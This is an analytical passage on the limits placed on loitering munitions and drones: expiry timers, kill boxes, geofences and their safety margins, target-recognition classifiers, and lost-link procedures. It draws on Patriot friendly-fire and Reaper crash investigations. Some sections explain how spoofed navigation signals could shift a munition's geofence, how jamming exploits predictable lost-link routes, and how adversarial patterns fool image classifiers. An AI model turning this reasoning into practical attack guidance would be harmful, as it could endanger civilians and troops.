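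The same error would be harmless in an expiry timer, amounting to about a hundredth of a second over four hours. Dhahran is relevant because the battery had, in effect, a 20-hour limit that nobody had chosen or announced. Its designers had expected crews to move it after a few hours. Israeli data showed the drift by 11 February, and the Army finished a correction on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the battery working, and soldiers can follow that kind of order without contacting headquarters.

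### Waiting for the clock to run out

The objection that an enemy can wait out a known time limit is strongest when waiting does him little harm. If his tanks are hidden in a barn and not needed elsewhere, he loses nothing by keeping them there for four hours until the munition expires. The munition is wasted if a commander sent it to destroy the tanks, but if he sent it to keep them from reaching a bridge before his own troops, the enemy's wait gives him the delay he wanted.

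Greer reports that the Nixon administration hoped the mines at Haiphong would persuade Hanoi that it could not outwait the Americans. Hanoi held out for more than eight months, longer than any mine laid in May could last, so without reseeding the port would have reopened before the peace agreement. The expiry time gave North Vietnam a reason to wait, which reseeding removed. Reseeding can do this only while the commander can reach the area and is willing to pay for more weapons. Hanoi also did not know the mines' settings, so it could not pick a safe day to send ships out.

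A designer can protect the secret further by making the expiry time random. Suppose a commander sends ten munitions, and each stops at its own random moment between four and six hours after launch. After five hours, about half have stopped, but the chance that all ten have stopped is only one in 1,024. A cautious enemy must wait nearly six hours, as he would if every munition lasted for six, but the average munition searches for only five. If a ceasefire begins after five hours, about five munitions are still in the air, and they fly for another half hour on average. With a fixed six-hour limit, all ten would fly for another hour.

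Random expiry makes lock-in worse than a fixed limit of four hours does, because some munitions last almost six hours. If the commander insists that every munition stop by four hours, the random times must all fall before then, which reduces the total search time. Random expiry also does little against an enemy who can wait until the maximum time has passed.

Everyone nearby can tell when a mine self-destructs, including a waiting enemy. If it goes inert silently instead, the enemy cannot tell whether it is still dangerous, but after the fighting neither can fishermen and merchant crews. Greer argues that the sweeping at Haiphong was unnecessary because most of the mines had already neutralised themselves, which Hanoi did not know. When North Vietnam delayed the release of American prisoners, Washington took advantage of Hanoi's ignorance by halting the clearance of the harbour until the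 releases resumed.

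## Kill boxes and geofences

The commander in the running example also confined his munition to an area of 10 km by 10 km, and an onboard geofence enforces that limit. Armed forces also confine crewed aircraft to areas, but those boundaries are set out in the crews' orders and on their maps. Such an area is usually a kill box, a defined area in which forces may attack for a set period without further coordination.

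### What a kill box permits

The current American manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, but the main rules are public in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-09*, which covers fire support for all the US services. Under this doctrine, a land commander may draw a fire support coordination line ahead of his troops. He approves air strikes short of that line in near real time, including strikes his staff planned earlier. If he opens a kill box there, aircraft may attack ground targets inside it without his further approval and without a controller to direct each attack.

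Opening a kill box saves time because the commander no longer has to approve each strike, but each approval was also a chance to stop a strike he no longer wanted. Once the box is open, he has to send a recall order instead.

The land, air or naval commander whose operation other forces are supporting establishes a kill box after consulting the commanders it affects. The commander's staff publish its type, when it takes effect and how long it lasts. The box includes the airspace above the target area, and its rules keep out aircraft and friendly ground forces not taking part.

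In a blue kill box, only aircraft may attack targets on the ground without further coordination. A purple box also allows artillery and rocket fire. Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith (2008) explain in *Kill Box Update* that a purple box usually sets a minimum height for the aircraft and a maximum height for the shells so that the shells do not hit the aircraft. Planners normally take the edges of a box from a standard map grid, but they can also follow a visible feature such as a river or draw a circle around a point.

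A kill box closes at the end of its published duration without a further message, just as an air tasking order expires. Closing it early takes a recall order that reaches every crew inside. FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025), a weak source because it is a guide for flight-simulator players, lists two remedies when friendly troops have to enter a box, which are to cancel it or to mark a no-fire area over the troops. Crews have to be told in either case.

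Some related measures may have no end time, like the rules of engagement in the 1969 plan for Haiphong. The Joint Chiefs' sample label for a free-fire area, into which any weapon may fire without coordination, gives either an eight-hour period or only a starting time.

### What the box leaves to the crew

Crews can attack inside a kill box without coordinating the attack, but they must still establish what the target is. The Joint Chiefs state that designating a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". Crews must still follow the rules of engagement and the law of war. Opening a box gives a pilot no new right to bomb a bus he finds on a road inside it.

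This division of labour makes sense for crewed aircraft because the pilot still checks each strike even though the commander no longer does. A loitering munition has no pilot, so it may be too dangerous to use in a kill box that is acceptable for crewed aircraft.

### The record in Iraq

Fillman and DeFore (2022) report in *Kill Box Update 2022* that planners in South Korea and West Germany were already drawing grids of kill boxes in the late 1970s. In the 1991 war against Iraq, air forces used kill boxes beyond the fire support coordination line. Each box measured 30 nautical miles (56 km) from north to south and slightly less from east to west. At the latitude of Kuwait, a box covered about 2,700 square kilometres, or 27 times the area in the running example. Pilots known as killer scouts passed on information about targets and kept the aircraft in a box out of each other's way.

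The 1991 kill boxes mainly organised air traffic. A crew could stay inside its box and still bomb anything within an area larger than Luxembourg, so the boxes are poor evidence of how well an area limit restrains an attack.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air planners called every square on the theatre's map a kill box and divided each into nine smaller squares, nominally 10 nautical miles on a side. Aircraft attacked enemy ground forces in "open" boxes, into which the land forces agreed not to fire artillery above a set height. A box that was not open could serve any purpose, so a controller might send a pilot to one to refuel. Permission to attack therefore depended on the box's current status.

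Neuenswander and colleagues describe how the services separated the two uses of "kill box" after the war. The first joint manual, published in 2005, reserved the term for areas where aircraft went to attack, and it introduced the blue and purple types. Its writers assumed that the armed forces would update their command software to match. Fillman and DeFore report that this did not happen, and that nobody recognised the error until 2020. The system that produced the airspace control order, the document that tells units which areas are in force, used a message format from 2004 that had no usable code for a kill box. Staffs could not carry out many of the instructions in the manual's 2014 and 2018 editions on their own computers.

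A test in 2021 produced a format that the older systems could transmit, but staffs at every level still had to track by hand whether each box was open. Fillman and DeFore estimate that the order may change up to 12 times a day early in a large war. A squadron that missed one change could attack in a box that its headquarters believed it had closed. Neither article gives figures for friendly fire or civilian deaths in kill boxes, so the history is better evidence of how hard it is to keep everyone's map current than of how well the boxes contained attacks.

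### How a geofence works

The computer in a munition applies a loaded geofence by itself, so nobody has to keep the munition's map matched to the one at headquarters. A planner, or sometimes the supplier, loads the boundary before launch, often as a list of corner coordinates. A typing error at this stage moves the boundary. If the planner enters a latitude of 48 degrees 30 minutes as 48.30 degrees, the corner ends up 22 km too far south, and the computer enforces the wrong boundary without any sign of a fault.

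In flight, the munition's computer repeatedly estimates its position, usually from satellite navigation, and checks whether that point lies inside the boundary. For a rectangle, this takes four comparisons. For an irregular shape, a common method is to draw an imaginary straight line outward from the point and count the edges it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. In a U-shaped area, for example, a line from one arm may leave that arm, enter the other and leave it, crossing three edges.

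A munition with a geofence limiting where it may attack has to check the target's position as well as its own. Its camera can pick up a truck 2 km away, outside the boundary, while the munition is still well inside. The computer calculates the truck's position by adding the truck's direction and distance to the munition's own position, so any error in the munition's position carries over to the truck's.

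The designer also has to choose whether the munition turns back at the edge, breaks off a dive, disables its warhead or crashes on purpose. Rocket ranges, which deal with much faster vehicles, often destroy those that reach the edge. Turning back takes space, because at 100 km/h in a 30-degree bank the munition's turning radius is about 135 m. Disabling the warhead takes almost no space but leaves explosive on the ground wherever the munition comes down.

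### The safety margin

The computer should forbid attacks some distance before the real boundary, since its position estimate may be wrong and it cannot react instantly. That distance is the safety margin, and for the munition in the example it has three parts:

margin = navigation error + distance travelled before reaction + blast radius

Suppose the munition has lost satellite navigation and its position estimate has drifted by up to 400 m. It needs three seconds to register the edge and disable its warhead, during which it flies about 85 m. The warhead can injure people 15 m from where it explodes. The margin is the sum of these distances, 500 m.

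This margin applies on every side, so a square box 10 km wide has a usable width of 9 km and keeps 81 per cent of its area. A box 3 km wide has a usable width of 2 km and keeps 44 per cent, and a box 1 km wide has no usable area. In general, a square box of side L with a margin m keeps a share of (1 − 2m/L)² of its area, so the same margin removes a much larger share of a small box than of a large one.

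With working satellite navigation, the position error might be 5 m and the margin about 105 m. The larger box would keep 96 per cent of its area and the smaller one 86 per cent. Jamming therefore removes little of the usable area in open country, where the commander can use a large box, but a great deal near a town, where he needs a small one.

The commander can also place the margin outside the box. If he wants the munition to search all 9 square kilometres of the small box, he has to treat everything within 500 m of it as an area where people may die. He then has to know that no civilians or troops of his own are in a square of 4 km by 4 km, or 16 square kilometres, which is almost twice the area the munition searches.

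A no-fire area inside the box needs a margin too. A commander who accepts a box with a village in it, against the Red Cross's advice, can cut out a circle around the houses. If the village has a radius of 1 km, the circle needs a radius of 1.5 km and removes about 7 of the 81 usable square kilometres. That is a small loss of area, but the circle protects the villagers only while they stay in the village.

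All of this assumes that 400 m is the largest error the munition could have. If it is only a typical error, some attacks could land outside the fence. For example, if errors towards the edge follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 m, about one in six attacks at the very edge of the usable area would land outside.

### Jamming and spoofing

Navigation satellites are about 20,000 km away, and their signals arrive so faint that even a fairly weak jammer nearby can drown them out. The receiver can normally detect jamming because the signal disappears. Spoofing transmits false signals that lead the receiver to compute a wrong position, and the receiver may show no sign of trouble.

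Jamming makes the position estimate less certain, and a well-designed munition can respond by widening its margin. Successful spoofing makes the estimate wrong, so the fence coordinates in the munition's memory correspond to different ground. If the false signals place the munition further west than it really is, the autopilot steers east to compensate. Once the position error reached 20 km, a munition over the town that the commander decided to spare, 20 km east of the box, would calculate that it was inside the fence.

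The munition can reject a crude attempt to falsify its position. At 100 km/h it flies 28 m in a second, so a reported jump of 5 km in that time must be false. A patient enemy would shift the reported position by 2 m each second, which looks much like a change in the wind. The error would reach 20 km in under three hours if the enemy's signals still covered the munition. The enemy may only want to stop the munition from searching the place where his tanks are, and have no interest in the town.

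Satellite signals also carry the time, so false signals could shift a munition's four o'clock limit along with its boundary if the munition sets its clock by them. A timer that counts four hours from launch on its own circuit does not depend on any signal.

For weapons that have a radio link, the fence tends to weaken when the link fails, because an enemy who wants to stop drones has reason to jam both the link and the satellite navigation that the fence depends on. Suppose each fails on one flight in five. Both would fail on one flight in 25 if the failures were unrelated, but may fail on nearly one in five if the same jammer causes them. A safety case that relies on the fence as a backup for the recall order has to use the higher figure.

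### Navigating without satellites

An inertial navigation system measures the munition's acceleration and rotation and uses them to calculate how far it has travelled since its last known position. It receives no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but its errors accumulate. A constant error b in measured acceleration causes a position error of about ½bt² after time t. If b is a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the munition is 18 m off after one minute, about 440 m off after five and nearly 1.8 km off after ten. An error of 0.06 degrees in the computed tilt has the same effect, because the system counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration.

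A sensor ten times as accurate only makes the position error take about three times as long to reach 400 m, 15 minutes instead of five.

The munition can slow the growth of its position error by combining the inertial system with its airspeed and compass heading, but it cannot correct for a change in the wind. An error of 1 m/s in the assumed wind puts it 3.6 km off after an hour. If the munition carries stored images of the terrain, its computer can match a road junction or riverbank in the camera's view to an image, find its position, and remove the accumulated drift. A camera that only measures ground speed slows the drift without removing it. Matching can fail in fog, over snow or open water, and where shelling has made the stored images out of date.

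To keep the error under 400 m with a drift of 1 m/s, the munition needs a new position at least every six or seven minutes. If it cannot get one, a careful designer would let the margin grow with the possible error, which shrinks the usable box:

| Minutes since last position fix | Safety margin (metres) | Usable share of a 10 km box | Usable share of a 3 km box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96% | 87% |
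| 5 | 400 | 85% | 54% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 64% | 11% |
| 30 | 1,900 | 38% | 0% |
| 60 | 3,700 | 7% | 0% |

The small box closes completely after 23 minutes and the large one after 82. A fence built this way acts as a second expiry time, usually earlier than the four-hour clock. This fits the American requirement that a weapon which cannot stay within its area must terminate the engagement. It also lets an enemy with a jammer shorten a four-hour search to less than an hour and a half.

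If the designer instead keeps the margin fixed at 500 m, the munition keeps searching for four hours while the box it patrols drifts. A steady drift of 1 m/s would move the box 14.4 km in that time, more than its own width, so by the end it would lie entirely outside the area the commander approved.

### When the ground inside changes

Even with perfect navigation, a geofence reflects only what the commander knew when he drew it. People who hear that a weapon cannot leave its box may conclude that it poses no danger outside the box and that its use is justified anywhere inside, but the second conclusion becomes less reliable every hour.

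Kill box doctrine keeps uninvolved troops out of the box through orders, but civilians are harder to keep out. A family driving home to check on its house has received no order, and a commander can rarely close the roads in territory that the enemy holds. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, distinguishes limits on the weapon from controls on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out for as long as the operation lasts. A geofence limits only the weapon, so it does not keep civilians out.

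Friendly troops take orders, but their positions change as they advance. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-03 Counterland* attributes most friendly fire and civilian casualties in close air support to confusion rather than faulty weapons, and it lists wrongly transmitted positions of friendly troops among the causes. During a fast advance, commanders move the fire support coordination line to keep pace. The Joint Chiefs recommend sending out a series of future lines beforehand so that each change needs only a short message. The munition cannot receive even that message, but it could store the lines and a time for each change.

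Suppose that troops are due to enter the southern edge of the box at noon and advance north at 2.5 km/h. The stored fence could move north at the same speed and reach the northern edge at four o'clock, which would give the munition on average half the box to search over the four hours. If the troops advanced at 3 km/h instead, by two o'clock they would be 1 km inside the area where the munition could attack, in armoured vehicles of the class that it targets. Keeping the fence 2 km ahead of the planned advance would allow for that error for the full four hours, but it would leave the munition on average only about a third of the box.

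## Restrictions on target class and circumstances

A munition needs a target class that its sensors can recognise, because a geofence does not separate an enemy tank from a tractor in the next field. A rule about circumstances can then exclude some members of the class, such as a friendly tank that answers a coded signal.

### How a weapon recognises a class

The simplest way to restrict a weapon to one class of target is to give it a sensor that responds to little else. A radar-seeking munition such as the Israeli Harpy homes in on radar pulses. Typically, such a seeker measures the frequency, length and spacing of the pulses and compares them with stored values for enemy radars. Cars, houses and people on foot transmit nothing similar, so they do not trigger an attack, but the blast can still harm people near the radar.

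Even this narrow class can include objects that the commander wants to spare, because two armies may own the same model of radar. Human crews also mistake friendly systems for enemy ones. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined friendly fire in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found that an American pilot had fired on an American Patriot air-defence battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

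Signature matching compares several measurements of an object with stored values. A munition that accepts anything six to eight metres long with a hot engine would reject a 12-metre bus but accept a seven-metre delivery van. If the designer also requires metal tracks, the munition rejects the van, but it also rejects armoured vehicles on wheels. Signature matching works better the more the target differs from its surroundings. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of a military submarine, but a profile for utility trucks used by enemy soldiers would also fit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

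An image classifier is a program that learns to recognise objects from labelled pictures. It typically gives each object a score, and the designer chooses the score above which the munition may attack. Lowering this threshold lets the munition detect more tanks, but it also mistakes more tractors for tanks. Older systems such as Patriot run on fixed if-then rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, argued in April 2026 that this difference matters after an accident, because engineers can trace which rule produced a bad result but often cannot explain what a trained classifier responded to.

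A designer can also give the munition a list of objects it must not attack, such as buses and ambulances. The list protects only objects that the munition recognises, so it may not protect an ambulance whose red cross is covered in mud. An exclusion list therefore works better alongside a narrow target class than in place of one.

The class also has to remain a lawful target until the strike. A civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they use it, so a lorry that was a lawful target when the profile was loaded may be a civilian object an hour later. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, largely because their status is less likely to change.

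### Rules about circumstances

The wording of a circumstance rule determines what happens when a sensor fails. If the seeker detects nothing, "attack only if the radar is transmitting" prevents the attack, while "attack unless a friendly signal replies" allows it.

The enemy can easily defend against the radar rule by switching the radar off. But this blinds his air defence, so the commander has achieved his aim without destroying anything if he wanted to protect bombers passing overhead. A designer could instead let the weapon remember the radar's position and continue the attack. Switching off would then no longer protect the radar or anyone who has moved in next to it.

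Rules about friendly signals rely on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded radio signal and a device on the aircraft replies automatically. A missing reply may mean that the aircraft is hostile, but it may also mean that the device is broken, the codes don't match or someone is jamming the frequency. Unlike time or geographic limits, this rule depends on a message from outside, and jamming can block the target's reply just as it can block a recall order from headquarters.

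The rule "attack unless the camera detects a person" has the same weakness, because a camera in fog detects nobody. The designer can fix this by also requiring an image clear enough to show a person. The munition then does not attack in fog, but the enemy can protect his vehicles with smoke. Even a perfect image shows only people outside the vehicle, so the rule does not protect patients in an armoured ambulance.

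### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's main task was to defend ground troops against ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry, which traced the error partly to the definition of the target class. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its base. The investigators thought the criteria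 should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Tighter criteria might have missed a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but the broad ones covered many weapons the battery was unlikely to face.

The friendly-signal rule failed at the same time. The investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not show, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. An encrypted reply would have prevented the attack. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure had disabled both modes, those codes would not have helped, but the investigators counted their absence as a contributory factor.

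The battery was also partly isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The investigators thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew had delegated authority to fire in self-defence but little outside information that could have led them to hold fire.

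The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but they were trained to react quickly and trust the system. This is a problem for a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. The crew had roughly twelve times as long and still fired. The group says that time is necessary but not sufficient.

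According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed a failure of the aircraft's IFF device and found that the crew that shot it down had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The British finding is more useful for designing limits, because a crew can follow a loose rule correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

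### The F/A-18

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries left the system in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give commanders a second look.

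On 2 April 2003, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false report to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired a missile, which destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The standby rule worked as its designers intended until the officer lifted it, not knowing or having forgotten that this would launch a missile.

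Central Command's account differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports investigators' findings that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version may explain the discrepancy, since an order to make the launchers ready had the same effect as an order to fire. In either version, agreement between the stations gave false reassurance. Agreement among three independent observers is good evidence, but if interference deceived all three stations, their agreement added little.

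The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) reports that the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire. The system still has the mode, so the restriction exists only in orders.

### Why a small error rate can be too high

The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their 11 engagements were against their own side. They shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile engaged.

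The same arithmetic applies to the munition's classifier. Suppose that it recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. The box contains 10 military vehicles, and the commander sends enough munitions to attack everything that the classifier accepts. If the classifier judges each vehicle once, the expected results are:

| Civilian vehicles in the box | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
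|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 500 | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 2,000 | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |

The share of vehicles classified as military that are actually civilian is fC ÷ (hM + fC), where M and C are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, h is the share of military vehicles that the classifier recognises and f is the share of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for military ones. A manufacturer can measure h and f in tests, but the commander largely determines M and C when he sets the area in which the weapon may attack.

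Suppose a box contains a town and 500 civilian vehicles, and the commander redraws it to leave out the town and all but 20 of the vehicles. With the same classifier, the wrong share falls from 34 to 2 per cent. To achieve this with the town inside the box, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. A limit on target class therefore depends heavily on the limit on area.

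The smaller box may also exclude targets. If four of the ten military vehicles are in the town, the commander gives up 3.8 correct attacks to avoid 4.8 wrong ones. He might consider that a serious loss if the four vehicles are rocket launchers shelling his troops.

The law of war sets no percentage threshold for this choice. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Five expected errors would clearly fail that test. It is less clear whether an expected 0.2 errors would fail it, but the commander would still have to take those errors into account.

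### When the targets leave

The 2 per cent figure assumes that the ten military vehicles are still there. If they withdraw at one o'clock, only civilian vehicles remain, so every later attack is wrong even though the classifier is no worse than before.

How much damage this does depends on how long the munition searches. If its camera covers a strip 2 km wide, a munition that can fly 400 km can search the whole box eight times. If the box contains 20 civilian vehicles and no military ones, the munition makes 160 judgments. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the munition has a 33 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle in the first hour and an 80 per cent chance over four hours.

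The errors may instead come from how particular vehicles look. A tractor with a long pipe on its roof might look like a tank to the classifier every time. If all errors were of this kind, the munition would have an 18 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, and nearly all of that risk would arise during its first search. A real classifier probably falls somewhere between these cases, so a shorter expiry time reduces the risk by an amount that is hard to predict.

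A munition can be required to recognise a vehicle twice before attacking. If its errors are independent, the second look reduces false alarms from one in 100 to one in 10,000, while the share of real targets that pass falls only from 95 to about 90 per cent. But if a tractor looks like a tank both times, the second look does not prevent the attack. A different type of sensor, such as a heat sensor, is more likely to catch the mistake.

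### Error rates outside the test range

The classifier's 1 per cent error rate is also valid only for conditions like those of the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives an example from Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Its image software was initially trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. After the Russian invasion of Ukraine, it was of little use to analysts tracking refugee movements there until developers added satellite images of the country. The group's source is a podcast interview and gives no error rate, so this is evidence that performance can drop in a new place, but not of how much. Maven presents its results to people, who can ignore bad ones, whereas a munition without a communications link would act on them.

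An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. The group cites researchers who used pieces of tape to make an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. On a battlefield, a similar pattern might make a tank look like a lorry, so the weapon would not attack it, or make a lorry look like a tank, which could kill the lorry's driver. A laboratory test on a road sign does not show how often this would work against a moving munition in poor light.

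Recent friendly-fire cases show that people also misidentify targets. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Navy investigators blamed poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" among the cruiser's crew and weak cohesion across the carrier group, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air attacks, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences. But The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter shot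 them down.

These incidents do not show whether crews or classifiers make fewer mistakes. Comparing the two would require counts of correct and mistaken identifications for each, among a similar mix of friends, enemies and civilians. A classifier that performs better than a tired crew over the open sea could easily perform worse in a town.

### Layers and a laser

A designer can combine these limits. The munition might attack only inside its assigned area, only before four o'clock, only a vehicle that matches both an image and a heat signature, and only when a clear picture shows nobody nearby. If it finds no such vehicle in time, it destroys itself. Each limit can catch errors that the others miss, unless the same fault defeats several of them. Combining them also rejects more real targets. If four independent checks each accept 95 per cent of real targets, only 81 per cent pass all four.

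Even if every layer works, the munition cannot recognise a surrender or a ceasefire. One remedy is to have it home in on a laser spot that a soldier or an aircrew holds on the chosen vehicle. Under the US definitions, it would then be semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. If the laser stops, a munition that attacks only marked vehicles will not attack. The person can also move the spot to an empty field, which works as a recall order that a radio jammer cannot block.

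The laser is most useful where a mistake is likely or would be serious, such as a village where one armed pickup stands among fifty ordinary ones. It is much less useful against a large armoured column in open country, where almost every vehicle is a target and one laser can mark only one at a time. Someone must keep the vehicle in view until the munition strikes, which exposes them to enemy fire. Smoke can also hide the laser spot. A commander who sent an unlinked munition because he had nobody within sight of the box cannot use this method.

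## Lost-link procedures in military drones

The crew of a remotely piloted drone can sit on another continent as long as a radio link connects them to the aircraft. When the link fails, the drone follows its lost-link procedure, a set of preloaded instructions that direct the autopilot until contact returns or the flight ends.

The link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries video and instrument readings back to the crew. The aircraft can detect when commands stop arriving, but not when the crew's screens go blank. In February 2016 a Predator, an armed American surveillance drone, lost its usable downlink while descending to land. According to the US Air Force investigation, its lost-link procedure never started because the aircraft was still responding to the crew's commands, although their readings had become extremely unreliable.

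### From the first missed signal

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes the lost-link procedure for the Shadow, a small US Army surveillance drone, when it flies in reserved airspace. The drone waits 15 seconds for the signal to return, then flies straight to a holding point that the crew chose before launch and circles there. If an hour passes without contact, the engine stops and a parachute opens. The procedure keeps the drone between 500 and 2,000 feet (about 150 and 610 m) above the ground, the only heights at which the parachute system works.

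The 15-second wait keeps the drone from abandoning its task whenever a hill or a steep turn briefly blocks the signal. At 110 km/h, the drone covers about 460 m in that time with nobody in control. A longer wait would make the drone harder to disrupt with short bursts of jamming but would also lengthen the time it flies uncontrolled.

Circling gives the crew time to restart their equipment or try another transmitter. Some procedures begin with a climb because direct radio contact reaches farther when the aircraft is higher. Over flat ground, the range is roughly 4.1 km times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, which is about 50 km at 150 m and 100 km at 600 m. The Shadow, however, stays low, where its parachute works.

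Larger drones usually fly home when they lose their link. The Air Force loads its Predators and Reapers with an "emergency mission", a list of waypoints and altitudes leading back towards an airfield where a local crew can regain contact by direct radio. The Navy programmed its Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, to return to its airfield and land.

American air traffic controllers expect every lost-link procedure to include a route, orbit points, altitudes and places to end the flight deliberately if the drone cannot be recovered, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. The details vary with the aircraft and the operation. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE, treats this variation as a problem because it makes a drone's behaviour harder for controllers to predict.

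Predictability makes a lost-link procedure easier for an enemy to exploit. An enemy who learns where drones go when they lose contact can jam one and put an anti-aircraft gun under its holding point. Even if he doesn't know the point, he can send the drone away from his troops by jamming it for longer than the timeout that triggers the procedure.

The procedure also needs time and height to work, so a route home can't help an aircraft that is moving fast on the ground. In September 2020, a Reaper was rolling along the runway after landing at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait when another crew tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the first aircraft lost its uplink, turned left and ran off the runway, suffering catastrophic damage.

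### A route that nobody had replaced

Two crews normally share a Reaper flight. One crew, at an airfield near the fighting, handles take-off and landing by direct radio. The other flies the mission by satellite, often from the United States. Each crew has its own emergency mission because the right route home depends on where the aircraft is. The pilot who takes over has to send the new emergency mission to the aircraft.

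The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Reaper crash on 6 May 2017, in the US Central Command region, shows how this can go wrong. The landing crew took control at 20:03 universal time. Less than two minutes later the pilot sent the new emergency mission, and "Emergency Mission Transmitting" appeared briefly on his screen, but the aircraft never received the mission. The message meant only that the ground station was transmitting, and pilots had no other way to check that they had sent the route.

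He had two more chances to send it during the descent, but the investigators found no evidence that he did. At 20:20 he changed the starting waypoint to number one and told his crew that the emergency mission was "good".

Five minutes later, a Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the downlink. The landing crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing, so they followed their checklist and switched off the uplink, which should have made the aircraft fly their emergency mission. Instead it climbed and flew away from the airfield, following the mission crew's old route. That route began far back in the mission area because the mission crew had not deleted the waypoints the aircraft had already passed.

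The manufacturer reviewed the data logs and found that the landing crew had changed the starting waypoint without uploading a new route. The pilot evidently meant the first point on his own list, but the aircraft flew to the first point on the old list.

Two common practices then kept crews from recovering the aircraft. Mission crews programmed the early waypoints to switch off the transmitter that an airfield crew needs to see the aircraft. The landing crew had also powered down the satellite modem soon after the handover, which freed the mission crew for other work, and nobody could turn it back on without the uplink. The Reaper ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. The crash cost $10.3 million and injured nobody.

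When the link failed, the aircraft was locked into following a route set by a crew that had handed over control 22 minutes earlier. The old route did no harm while the new crew could steer, and it took effect only when they could no longer correct it.

The investigators found no sign that anyone had broken written rules, so stricter obedience would not obviously have saved the aircraft, but a design change might have. If the Reaper had sent its stored route back for the pilot to compare with his own, the error would have been exposed while the link still worked. If it had calculated the route's length and skipped waypoints that its fuel did not allow, the harm afterwards would have been reduced.

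The US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) instead relies on crews, who must cover the emergency mission setup in their planning and in every changeover briefing. This helps a pilot who would otherwise take over without knowing the route. It would have helped the pilot in 2017 less, because he knew which route he wanted and believed the aircraft had it.

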